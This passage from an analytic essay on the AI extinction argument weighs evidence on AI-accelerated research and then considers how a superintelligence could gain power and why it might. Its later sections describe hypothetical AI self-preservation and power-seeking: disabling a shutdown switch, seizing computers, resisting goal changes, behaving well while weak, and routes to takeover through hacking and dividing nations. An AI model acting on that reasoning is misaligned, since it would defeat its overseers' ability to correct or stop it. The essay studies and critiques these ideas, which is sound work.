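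The AI tools in that trial are long out of date, so it doesn't show how useful current tools are. It is still a reason to distrust productivity surveys, although engineers in 2026 may have become better at judging tools they use all day. In a separate METR survey in 2026, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over 16 points would be about 4% per point, below every threshold in the table.

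The trial could also raise the estimate. If AI was slowing engineers down at the start of the period, a fourfold uplift at the end would be a larger change. If the 19% figure is taken literally, productivity would have risen 4.8-fold, or almost 10% per point, which is still below 15%.

A bigger problem is that research effort depends on computing power for experiments as well as on engineers' productivity. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour has a weight of one-third in research and everything else stays the same, making labour four times as productive raises research effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3% per point over 16 points.

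The survey and the 16-point gain in ECI may not refer to the same model. The engineers' estimate appears in the documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, while the gain is the difference between 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. If the engineers had a more capable model than Opus 4.8 in mind, dividing their estimate by 16 overstates the effect of each point.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the missing number from company budgets. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems by the percentage increase in AI researchers that would be worth as much as a one-point ECI gain. Older data suggest that a one-point gain is worth as much as running 15 to 30% more copies of the model. To reach the 15% threshold, companies would have to spend about half their research budgets on running AI researchers even if the true figure is 30%, and practically all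 of their budgets if it is 15%.

No company publishes this share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal programming had grown a hundredfold in six months. Since no share can exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, and it could still be small. The estimate of what a better model is worth is also weak, because it combines two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models.

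### Why the figure may be rising

An average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. Suppose research effort doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four. The average would still be 9%, but the recent figure would be about 17% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is probably increasing. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, since neither GPT-1 nor GPT-2 could do much research.

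There are good reasons to expect this pattern. When a model can complete only part of a research task, a person has to do the rest, and checking the model's work may take as long as doing it by hand. A slightly better model that can complete the whole task may save most of that person's time. But each further point could bring less benefit later, if human judgement or a shortage of chips becomes the bottleneck.

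Other evidence suggests that AI is contributing more to research, though it cannot be converted into a percentage per ECI point. Anthropic compared the choices that human researchers and Claude made in AI research. Its models from 2025 made better choices than the humans in 50% of cases, and Mythos Preview did so in 64%. AI systems generally beat people on optimisation problems, such as making a program run faster, when the people have between 8 and 40 hours. They still often fail at complicated debugging, where the first difficulty is finding out what has gone wrong.

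These successes may overstate what AI could achieve with more time, because a system working alone on one algorithm may soon run out of improvements.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's own figures

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Claude "leads" a task (AL4) if it can complete most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL3, it does large parts of a task under close human direction.

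Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at one of these two levels or above. None of it was fully autonomous (AL5), which would require an AI system to find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement.

This is a very fast change, but the share of work that Claude leads doesn't measure how much faster research has become. Suppose the shares of work correspond to shares of people's time, the 26% now takes no human time, and the other 74% takes as long as before. Anthropic's research would then be only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude's help with the rest of the work could raise that figure, while the time people spend supervising Claude would lower it. Anthropic also reports finding no sustained twofold acceleration, which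 fits better with a modest speed-up than with its engineers' estimate of fourfold productivity.

The index is a prototype. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic made it by examining Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work. Written records show who produced a piece of code more clearly than who had the idea for it. If the models consistently overrate AI's part, the index would be too high, though its rise since February might still be real.

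Anthropic's programming figures show how output can grow faster than progress. Claude writes about 80% of the company's code. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures showing that the number of lines each engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But people have to check the code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck. Lines of code are also a poor measure of research, since a long program may do the same job as a short one.

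OpenAI used a different measure. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had succeeded. It defines a research intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

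The definition requires much less than the extinction argument's first premise, under which AI does so much of the research that progress no longer depends on the number of human researchers. OpenAI's staff still choose the research priorities and give each agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) a well-defined problem. More than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The figure leaves out tasks on which people helped but the agent failed.

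OpenAI also calculated that its agents do 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace, so it doesn't mean that AI has more than quadrupled the company's research staff. When agents are cheap to run, a researcher may have five of them try the same idea in different ways, or ask for an experiment that nobody would have thought worth a day of a person's time. The extra work has some value, but less than the same number of days from a good researcher who could choose what to work on.

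Both companies know far more about their research than any outsider does, and both have an interest in how it looks. Evidence of fast progress can attract investors and staff, but evidence of AI systems that improve themselves can attract regulators, so the direction of any bias is hard to guess. The companies also lack a common definition, so these figures cannot show which has automated more of its research.

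### Checks from outside the companies

METR has had some access to the evidence behind Anthropic's judgements. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined the claim, in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. Models had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the tests could no longer show how close Opus 4.6 was to replacing a researcher. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members instead. A survey that small can detect a dramatic change, but it would be of little use for telling whether a new model had raised research effort by 9% or 15%.

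Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on whole research projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Opus 4.8 two questions from unpublished research for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results. Repeating one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome.

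Two projects are too few to establish a general success rate, and researchers may judge work harshly when it answers their own question differently. Still, the result suggests why engineering output has grown so much faster than research. An agent can write the code and run the experiments without knowing which experiments would settle the question, or whether the answer is convincing. If people still have to make those judgements, adding more agents soon gives them more results than they can assess.

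Ramez Naam, a technology writer, raised a related objection to OpenAI's figures in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026). On his reading of OpenAI's data, performance on real research tasks has been flat. OpenAI reported growth in every category of research activity since the beginning of 2026. Both could be true if its staff were using agents much more without the agents becoming much better at research. Flat performance would count against the idea that each new model greatly increases what AI can contribute. Research as a whole could still have sped up, because researchers can learn to give agents the tasks they do well, and a cheaper agent is useful even if no more capable.

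Another approach is to look for acceleration in the capability of companies' models rather than in how the companies do their research. Claude Mythos Preview seemed to be an example, because its ECI score, as Anthropic calculated it, was well above the earlier trend. *Over eight months of progress in two* considers whether the jump was real and whether it would last. Anthropic might have concentrated on the benchmarks it uses internally, which would make its score higher than one from Epoch AI's independent tests. Naam adjusted the score to match public results and found a smaller jump, but his adjustment may contain errors, since at least one older model in his graph has the wrong score.

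Even a real jump could have a simpler cause than AI doing AI research, such as a larger model. Leaked information suggested that Mythos Preview belonged to a new class of models larger than Opus. A company that trains a much bigger model than usual can make several months' progress at once, but it cannot repeat this every few months unless its computing power grows fast enough. Attributing an acceleration to AI research by AI would require subtracting the contribution of extra computing power, and there is little public information on how much companies have used to train their models since 2024.

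### What the companies could measure

The most useful figures already exist inside the companies or would be fairly easy to collect. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the growth in each company's software efficiency, how it divides its research budget between people, data, experiments and running AI systems, and the share of technical advances that AI produced. Outsiders could use these figures to replace most of the assumptions behind the 15% threshold.

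A randomised trial would be the most direct way to measure the effect of better models on research. A company could give half of its research teams a new model, leave the others with the previous one for a few months, and compare their progress. If the new model scored one ECI point higher and the teams using it achieved 15% more with the same people and computing power, the loop would be at about the threshold under Cunningham and colleagues' assumptions. A difference this small would be hard to detect because research projects vary so much, and competing companies would be reluctant to withhold their best model from half of their researchers.

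The trial would also measure the effect of only one improvement. The next improvement of the same size could have a larger or smaller effect, as Ord's warning about local measurements implies. Companies would have to repeat the trial with each new model to find out whether the effect was growing or shrinking, and if progress accelerated sharply, each result would be out of date sooner than the last.

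## Why greater intelligence might mean power over humans

An intelligence explosion would produce systems far better than people at intellectual work, but intellectual ability does not always bring power. The best mathematicians rarely run countries, and a superintelligent system would begin with no army, land or money of its own. The third premise of the extinction argument, that such a system could overpower humanity, is therefore a separate claim.

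A superintelligence would need what Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage* to gain power over humans, meaning a lead large enough for one agent to overpower all others. In *Superintelligence*, he compares people with gorillas. Gorillas are far stronger than humans, but their survival now depends more on human decisions than on anything they do. He attributes this to a modest human advantage in general intelligence, which made language, technology and complex societies possible. A superintelligence could have a much larger advantage over people.

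### What software can do that brains cannot

In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute listed advantages that AI would have over people simply because it is software. A brain must fit inside a skull, while a computer can fill a warehouse. Nerve fibres carry signals at no more than about 75 metres per second, while software can move to faster chips. Neurons also fire too slowly for a brain to quickly do anything that takes more than about a hundred sequential steps.

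Software is also easy to copy and change. A person needs some twenty years of upbringing and education, but a company with spare chips can duplicate a trained system as fast as it can copy the files. Developers can alter one copy, test it and keep the change if it works. Muehlhauser and Salamon also thought that copies with the same goals could avoid many of the conflicts that make human organisations inefficient.

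This advantage in coordination is less certain than the others, because identical copies of an AI would work toward the same outcome only if their goals do not refer to themselves. If each copy aims to keep itself running, two copies that need the same chip would compete for it.

Copies and speed can multiply an AI workforce. Suppose a company has enough chips to run 100,000 copies of a system as good as a skilled researcher. If each copy thinks ten times as fast as a person and works 168 hours a week instead of 40 (4.2 times as long), together they do the work of 100,000 × 10 × 4.2 = 4.2 million full-time researchers. The world has about ten million human researchers, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025).

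Greater speed would also shorten reasoning in which each step depends on the last, while adding more copies would not. A chain of such reasoning that takes one person ten years would take one of these copies about 12 weeks.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the number of AI copies could grow 25-fold a year if recent trends continued. The computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, and efficiency gains let the same chips run about ten times as many copies each year at a given level of ability. In their conservative scenario, developers can no longer scale up training, no software explosion occurs, and the number of copies grows fivefold a year. The table applies both rates to the example.

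| Time | Equivalent human researchers, fivefold growth | Equivalent human researchers, 25-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.2 million | 4.2 million |
| After 1 year | 21 million | 105 million |
| After 2 years | 105 million | 2.6 billion |

These figures assume that every copy can do every part of a researcher's job, that nobody has to wait for experiments, and that the last million workers are as useful as the first million. The last assumption is clearly too generous. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves assume that a hundred times as much research effort would make research only about 30 times as fast.

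They think the headcount also understates the change because developers could use better technology to make the systems more intelligent instead of more numerous. In 1999, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against tens of thousands of people, who voted on moves suggested by four strong players. Chess suits this comparison between intelligence and numbers because a better player needs no extra equipment, but much scientific and military work does require equipment.

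### Persuasion, money and computer networks

A system with no body could still affect the physical world by persuading, paying or deceiving people so that they build and move things for it. Computers also control much of the world's money, communications and machinery. A system that was very good at breaking into them could obtain information, funds and chips to run more copies of itself, and could disrupt the communications of people trying to stop it. However, operators can disconnect or repair their machines, and controlling a bank's computers does not produce steel or electricity.

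Making money is one of the easier abilities to test. Scott Alexander's blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) reports a company founder's claim that his AI forecaster turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. The founder did not expect to repeat this, because his system had already taken most of the easy money and was now competing with similar systems. Even a very capable trader can win only what others are willing to risk, so an AI would probably have to sell useful work to become very wealthy, and by default the proceeds would go to the company that ran it.

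The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will gain much power through persuasion. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that it will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They point out that many tests measure only whether AI can persuade people to do something small, such as change an opinion or give a £20 bonus to charity. People often give to charity anyway, so success in such a test is weak evidence that AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

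But a system seeking power might rarely need people to act against their own interests. An employee who takes a well-paid job, a manager who buys the cheapest service and a minister who wants faster growth could all give it more control while pursuing their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction could therefore be correct, and a system could still gain power this way.

### Experiments, factories and time

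People would find it much harder to resist a system with technology decades ahead of their own than to resist a persuader or change a password. An army from 1920, for example, would have little chance against one from 1990. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term *technology explosion* for a large and sustained rise in the speed of technological progress. Using a version of Jones's equation, they calculate that making a century's progress in ten years would take roughly a 600-fold increase in research effort over the decade. In their conservative scenario, effort grows ten-million-fold and produces more than three centuries' worth of progress.

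That calculation leaves out the time that physical work takes. A drug trial has to wait for patients' bodies to respond, and engineers have to build and test prototypes. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI researchers could plan each experiment very carefully, learn more from old data and replace some experiments with simulations. They also expect companies to build more laboratories when thinking is abundant and equipment is scarce. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is still more likely than not.

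MacAskill and Moorhouse's answer depends on how well thought can substitute for equipment. When they add equipment to their equation, they assume that extra thinking can always make up for a lack of equipment. If the two are complements, as labour and computing power may be in AI research, progress soon reaches a limit. They also consider a model in which AI researchers run out of tasks to do in parallel. There, the ten-million-fold increase makes progress only somewhat more than ten times as fast, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade is then no longer clear.

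They also argue that total progress could be very fast even if some fields stood still, because fields that need few experiments, such as computer science and mathematics, could make up the difference. Total progress is less relevant to the extinction argument, since a century of progress in theoretical economics would not help a system overpower anyone, but a few decades of progress in the right fields might be enough to do so.

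To use new technology on a large scale, a system would also need factories. Today, a company that keeps buying machines eventually runs short of people to operate them. If AI and robots could do almost all of that work, industry could expand without waiting for workers. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the result an *industrial explosion*. In one of their examples, each automated factory can build a copy of itself in two years, and three-quarters of the factories are always doing so. The number of factories grows by 75% every two years and doubles about every two and a half years.

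Robots might multiply faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a $100,000 robot that does the job of a manual worker on $50,000 a year. Because it works almost around the clock, it does about five times as much and earns $250,000 a year. After $25,000 in annual running costs, it pays for itself in under six months. No such robot existed when they wrote, and they compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person. They also note that a fruit fly population can double its total weight in less than a week, which shows that fast self-copying is physically possible. But flies don't need chip factories to reproduce, so the example is weak evidence of how soon machines could do the same.

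Until industry is automated, AI systems depend on people to run power stations, mine metals and replace broken chips. A system that killed everyone before then would soon stop working, so one that needed to keep running to achieve its goals would have good reason to wait. The delay could give people time to respond, but a system might not wait if it killed people by accident or did not need to survive.

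### Whether intelligence explains human dominance

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the comparison with apes. They argue that the important property is power, the ability to change one's environment, and that humans owe their power to technology and knowledge. Modern people have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate. On this view, the gap in power between people and gorillas comes from thousands of years of accumulated culture, so it reveals little about what one very intelligent mind could do.

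The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives an example in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). In the 1840s, Sir John Franklin's British naval expedition became trapped in the Arctic, and every man died in a region where Inuit had lived for centuries. The sailors were presumably no less intelligent than the Inuit, but they had not inherited the knowledge of how to hunt seals and make suitable clothing there.

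This is a strong objection to the idea that a lone superintelligence could work out everything for itself. It is weaker against AI systems that learn from a large part of what humanity has written, because they begin with much of human culture. Whatever one copy learns can also pass to the others at once, so a large population of copies could build up its own knowledge. Some expertise is harder to get. Forethought expects AI to take longer to automate chip research because the field relies on specialised knowledge that researchers pass on from master to apprentice.

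The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) objects to treating AI models as self-motivated agents in the making. It compares them to libraries, languages, markets and bureaucracies, which organise knowledge and activity that come from people. The comparison fits a chatbot that answers questions better than it fits an agent that works on a task for hours without help. It is also only partly reassuring, since markets and bureaucracies already have great power over people who cannot control them.

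The case of the gorillas shows that a species with better brains can come to dominate stronger ones. But this took a very long time, and the gorillas had not designed humans, could not read their plans and had no way to switch them off. Humans would start with all three advantages over AI, although they might lose them.

### What no intelligence could predict

Some events are hard to predict however clever the forecaster is. If small errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring the weather a thousand times more accurately would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. A more intelligent forecaster would still need those measurements.

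Narayanan and Kapoor think political events are similarly uncertain and that people already forecast them about as well as anyone can. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander calls this prediction a great test of their view. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament with about fifty questions, two humans finished ahead of the best AI system. Alexander judged that the best humans and the best AI systems were too close to tell apart.

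That result is compatible with the prediction, because the AI forecasters matched people but did not outperform them. But they were still improving, and Alexander expected a decisive answer within two years. Narayanan and Kapoor's similar claim about persuasion will look more plausible if AI forecasters level off near the best humans, and less plausible if they go well beyond them.

An AI that could not forecast events in detail could still gain power over humans. A good general cannot predict a battle in detail, but can keep reserves and react faster than the enemy. Defenders face the same uncertainty as attackers, so uncertainty alone does not favour the defenders. It would still make a complicated plan to overpower humanity risky, and a system that expected people to shut it down after a failed attempt might not try.

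### How large the lead would have to be

People would also have AI to help them. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI. They accept that AI will keep getting more capable, but want to stop capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. Engineers could give each system access only to what it needs, monitor its behaviour, and install circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to want such controls, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable.

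Narayanan and Kapoor's own example of chess shows how this defence could fail. A person playing with the help of a chess program can hardly do better than accept its moves. If defence against a superintelligence were like chess, people would have to follow an AI's advice without being able to check it, and would be safe only if that AI acted in their interests. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that few real tasks are like chess, and that people can build narrow automated tools for the ones that need superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor.

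They also expect AI to change the economy slowly, since companies took decades to reorganise around electricity and computers. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens objects that gradual effects do not make AI a normal technology. Slow adoption is also less of an obstacle to a hostile system than to a company selling software, because the system would not have to wait for customers or regulators to approve its actions, though it would still need machines that somebody had built.

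How far one system could get ahead depends on the type of intelligence explosion. Forethought's three types differ in their delays, in how likely progress is to keep accelerating, and in who would control the necessary resources.

| What AI improves | Main delay | Chance of acceleration | Who would hold power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months to train a model | About 50% | Owners of existing chips and the best algorithms, perhaps one company |
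| Software and chip technology | Many months to print new chips | About 75% | More countries, mainly the United States and allies that help make chips |
| Software, chip technology and chip production | Years to build chip factories | About 90% | Many countries, probably including China and the Gulf states |

Forethought calls these percentages very rough, and they leave out obstacles such as regulation and war. The table also shows a difficulty for the extinction argument. An explosion in software alone is the kind most likely to put one system far ahead, but that system would start with no new factories or robots. If the explosion included industry, it would provide physical power, but many countries would share it. Forethought describes one way around this, in which a large software explosion improves technology enough to shorten the delays in making chips and start industrial growth quickly,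 so that the leader could keep its lead while factories were built.

The lead a hostile AI system would need also depends on how much computing power its opponents have. Suppose the system controls 10% of the world's AI chips and its opponents use the rest against it. To match the amount of AI work they can do, it has to get nine times as much out of each chip. At the tenfold yearly gain in efficiency that MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate, it would need a lead of about 11 months. If progress were ten times as fast, five weeks would be enough.

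Such a lead would only make the two sides equal in the amount of AI work they could do. To overpower its opponents, the system would need a further advantage in quality, weapons or surprise. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and that lead did not by itself result in world domination. But the United States did not try to take over the world, so the case cannot show whether it could have succeeded.

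The calculation also assumes that everyone else works together, which may be its least realistic assumption. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Smallpox had killed many of its defenders, and tens of thousands of the Aztecs' local enemies fought on Cortés's side. A system that could set countries against one another, or offer some of them an advantage over their rivals, would need a much smaller lead than one facing a united humanity.

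## Why such a system might act against human interests

A system able to overpower humanity would be dangerous only if it had some reason to do so. The fourth premise of the extinction argument is that, unlike the docile machine Good hoped for, the system would have goals incompatible with human survival, even if it hated no one and no human attacker gave it orders. The usual defence of this premise combines the claims that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal and that almost any goal would give it reasons to gather resources and keep itself running.

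### Intelligence and goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and instrumental goals as steps towards it. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. That skill is as useful for counting the grains of sand on a beach as for curing a disease, so it doesn't determine which of the two an agent will pursue.

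He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis fits David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire, but Bostrom argues that it could be true even if Hume was wrong. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of an imaginary man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man could still be a brilliant planner, and brilliant planning would be enough to make a machine powerful. There may be moral truths that every fully rational being would obey, but a machine could be very powerful without being fully rational in that sense.

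The orthogonality thesis concerns only what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to switching between this modest claim and a much stronger one about how likely hostile AI is. The objection is fair. A brilliant person could care only about bottle caps, but that is no reason to expect the next brilliant person one meets to do so.

Bostrom's reason for thinking that strange goals are likely as well as possible was that an AI with a simple goal would be easier to build than one with human values. This was more convincing when people expected programmers to write an AI's goals by hand. Developers now train AI systems on huge amounts of human writing and then reward the behaviour they like, so the resulting goals are unlikely to be random. But developers still cannot choose a goal directly, because different goals can produce the same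 behaviour during training. A system rewarded for answers people approve of might come to aim for true answers, approval, or high scores by any available means. Its developers might not find out which until these goals required different actions.

### From digits of pi to resisting shutdown

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that even a harmless goal could lead to harmful behaviour. He described several "drives", meaning tendencies that advanced AI systems will have unless their designers explicitly counteract them. Bostrom developed the idea into the thesis of *instrumental convergence*, which holds that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue the same means. The means he listed are survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge.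 Most people file their tax returns without any urge to do so, because not filing would interfere with nearly everything else they want.

One of Bostrom's examples is a system whose only final goal is to calculate digits of pi. Suppose the goal is to calculate as many digits as possible, and the system's computer can produce a trillion a day for 1,000 days. If there is a 50% chance that its operators will switch it off tomorrow, the expected total is about 500 trillion digits. If the system could try to disable the switch, with a 90% chance of success and immediate shutdown if it failed, the expected total would rise to 900 trillion. It would therefore try to disable the switch, even if it did not fear death or value its own existence.

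By the same arithmetic, the system could expect to gain from acquiring more computers. Suppose it could spend 100 days taking over other machines, calculating nothing in the meantime, and then work ten times as fast. It would have 9,000 trillion digits by day 1,000 instead of 1,000 trillion. Even with an 80% chance that people would catch it and shut it down before it calculated anything, the attempt would yield 1,800 trillion digits on average.

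The system would also have reason to improve its own programming and to stop anyone from changing its goal, since a later version with a different goal would calculate fewer digits of pi. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013) adds that such systems would keep several copies of their data and spread themselves across different places, because damage is usually local. The system might treat people as a threat or as users of something it needs. Bostrom points out that it might cooperate with people as long as that produced more digits, and act against them as soon as it expected more digits without them. Its good behaviour while it was weak would therefore be poor evidence of how it would behave later.

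In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro applied this reasoning to a chess-playing robot, which he thought would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess" unless its designers were very careful. He did not expect restrictions to help much, because an intelligent system would treat any barrier to its goal as another problem to solve.

Even an agent with a limited goal might keep using resources after reaching it. Bostrom considers an agent that only has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, there is still a tiny chance that it has miscounted or that one is faulty. The agent could use more resources to check again and again, and if its goal doesn't penalize checking, it has no reason to stop. This problem looks easier to fix than the others. A goal that included a small penalty for using energy, or that counted 99% certainty as good enough, would let the agent finish.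 But designers who train a system instead of writing out its goal would still have to make sure that it had learned the limit along with the task.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

These examples could be unusual ones picked to make a point, so Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) looked for a general result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They modelled an agent that moves between a finite number of states, receives a reward in each, and always follows the best possible plan. They asked which actions are best under most *reward functions*, where a reward function lists how much each state is worth to the agent.

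A small decision tree gives the idea:

```
Start
 |-- Allow shutdown --> Off
 |-- Stay on --> choose one:
                  |-- Library
                  |-- Workshop
```

The agent stays forever in whichever of the three final states it reaches. Suppose one state is worth 2 points to it, another 1 and the last 0. There are six ways to assign these values.

| Value of Off | Value of Library | Value of Workshop | Best first move |
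|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | Allow shutdown |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | Allow shutdown |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | Stay on |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | Stay on |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | Stay on |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | Stay on |

Suppose an AI system can either allow itself to be shut down, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose between two others. These three states can be ranked in six ways, and staying on is best in four of them. If staying on gave the system a choice of 999 final states instead of two, allowing shutdown would be best for only one reward function in a thousand.

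The proof by Turner and colleagues takes any reward function that makes Off the best state and swaps the values of Off and Library. This gives a reward function that makes staying on best, so staying on is best at least as often as allowing shutdown. Staying on is also best when Workshop is the best state, which makes it best more often overall.

Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state, roughly, as the best result it can get from there, averaged over many reward functions. If the value of each final state is a random number between 0 and 1, this average is 1/2 for an agent in Off, where it has no choices, and 2/3 for an agent that can pick the better of Library and Workshop.

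They proved that, under some technical conditions, an action tends to be best, and to lead to more power in this sense, if the options it leaves open include a copy of those the alternative leaves open. They also proved that, for agents that care only about their average reward over an unlimited future, most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown when the agent has several other states in which it could remain. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it best to stay alive, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's normal score.

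Power in this sense can be harmless, since an agent that avoids breaking a vase is also keeping its options open. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know when an agent that seeks power would take it away from others. They also note that real systems rarely find the best possible plan or have complete information about their surroundings.

Later work removed the assumption of perfect planning. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) found similar tendencies in many other ways of making decisions, provided that changing some setting, such as the goal, can redirect the decision towards different outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the prediction to trained systems "insofar as" they optimise the reward they were trained on. Whether real systems do so is an empirical question.

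Thorstad argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that results of this kind are a weak basis for expecting AI systems to disempower humanity. One difficulty is that the table above counts each of the six reward functions once, as if a developer were equally likely to end up with any of them. A developer who wanted an obedient system would aim for one that valued Off most whenever its operators asked it to shut down. The theorems make it plausible that a carelessly chosen goal would be dangerous, but they don't establish how often a careful developer would fail to give a system the intended goal.

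### When power is not worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him achieve many of his aims, but he does not try to become a billionaire, because he would rather spend the time on other things and would probably fail. Likewise, a system whose only goal was to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would do worse if it stopped to develop new technology or collect resources.

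Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are a random sample of all possible desires about how the world might be, to find out which means are worth pursuing in general. Without convergence, each action available to Sia should be equally likely to suit her desires. He finds instead that she tends to prefer actions that leave less to chance, actions that preserve her present desires, and actions that give her more choices later. He finds no general tendency towards survival, greater intelligence, better technology or more resources, and concludes that instrumental convergence gives at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe.

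The preference for more choices later resembles the result of Turner and colleagues, but more choices do not necessarily mean more power. A shop with forty kinds of jam offers more choices than a room with a single button for launching missiles, but few people would say that it offers more power. The tendency may also be slight, since Gallow counts any probability above an equal chance as a tendency.

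Random desires may be a poor guide to real AI systems, though. Companies want systems that can finish long projects, make money and solve hard problems, and more time, money and computing power usually help with these. Instrumental convergence could therefore be stronger among the goals developers try to give AI than among all possible goals. But developers can also try to train systems to finish a project within the limits people set, which a random sample of desires would hardly ever include.

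*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes even the claim that agents tend to preserve their goals. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to do what its goals require. For example, a woman who stops wanting to be a pianist is not irrational when she stops practising. But an agent may have to decide beforehand whether to let someone change its goal. If it still wants to compute digits of pi when it decides, and expects the change to result in fewer of them, it has a reason to refuse.

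The strength of such reasons also matters. Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. If raising the chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99% counts, an agent could have a reason to seize almost anything. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with states, which seek power but do not necessarily destroy all their competitors, partly because they may care a little about people in other states. A system that placed even a small value on human welfare might leave people alive if doing so interfered little with its other goals.

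### Whether a superintelligence would question its goals

The system in the pi example never asks whether digits of pi are worth having. People do sometimes decide that their goals are foolish or wrong, and a machine more intelligent than any person should be able to do the same. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, conclude from this that the standard argument uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. They state the argument as follows:

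1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They argue that "intelligence" in the first premise means *general* intelligence, the kind humans have but much more of it, while in the second it means *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. They accept each premise in its own sense, but they say the conclusion doesn't follow because the word changes meaning. The same error would let someone conclude from "banks hold money" and "rivers have banks" that rivers hold money. They then test the argument using the same sense in both premises.

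| Sense used in both premises | AI escapes human control | Any intelligence can go with any goal |
|---|---|---|
| General intelligence | True | Doubtful, because the system could reflect on its goals and revise them |
| Instrumental intelligence | Doubtful, because the system could not see beyond its task | True |

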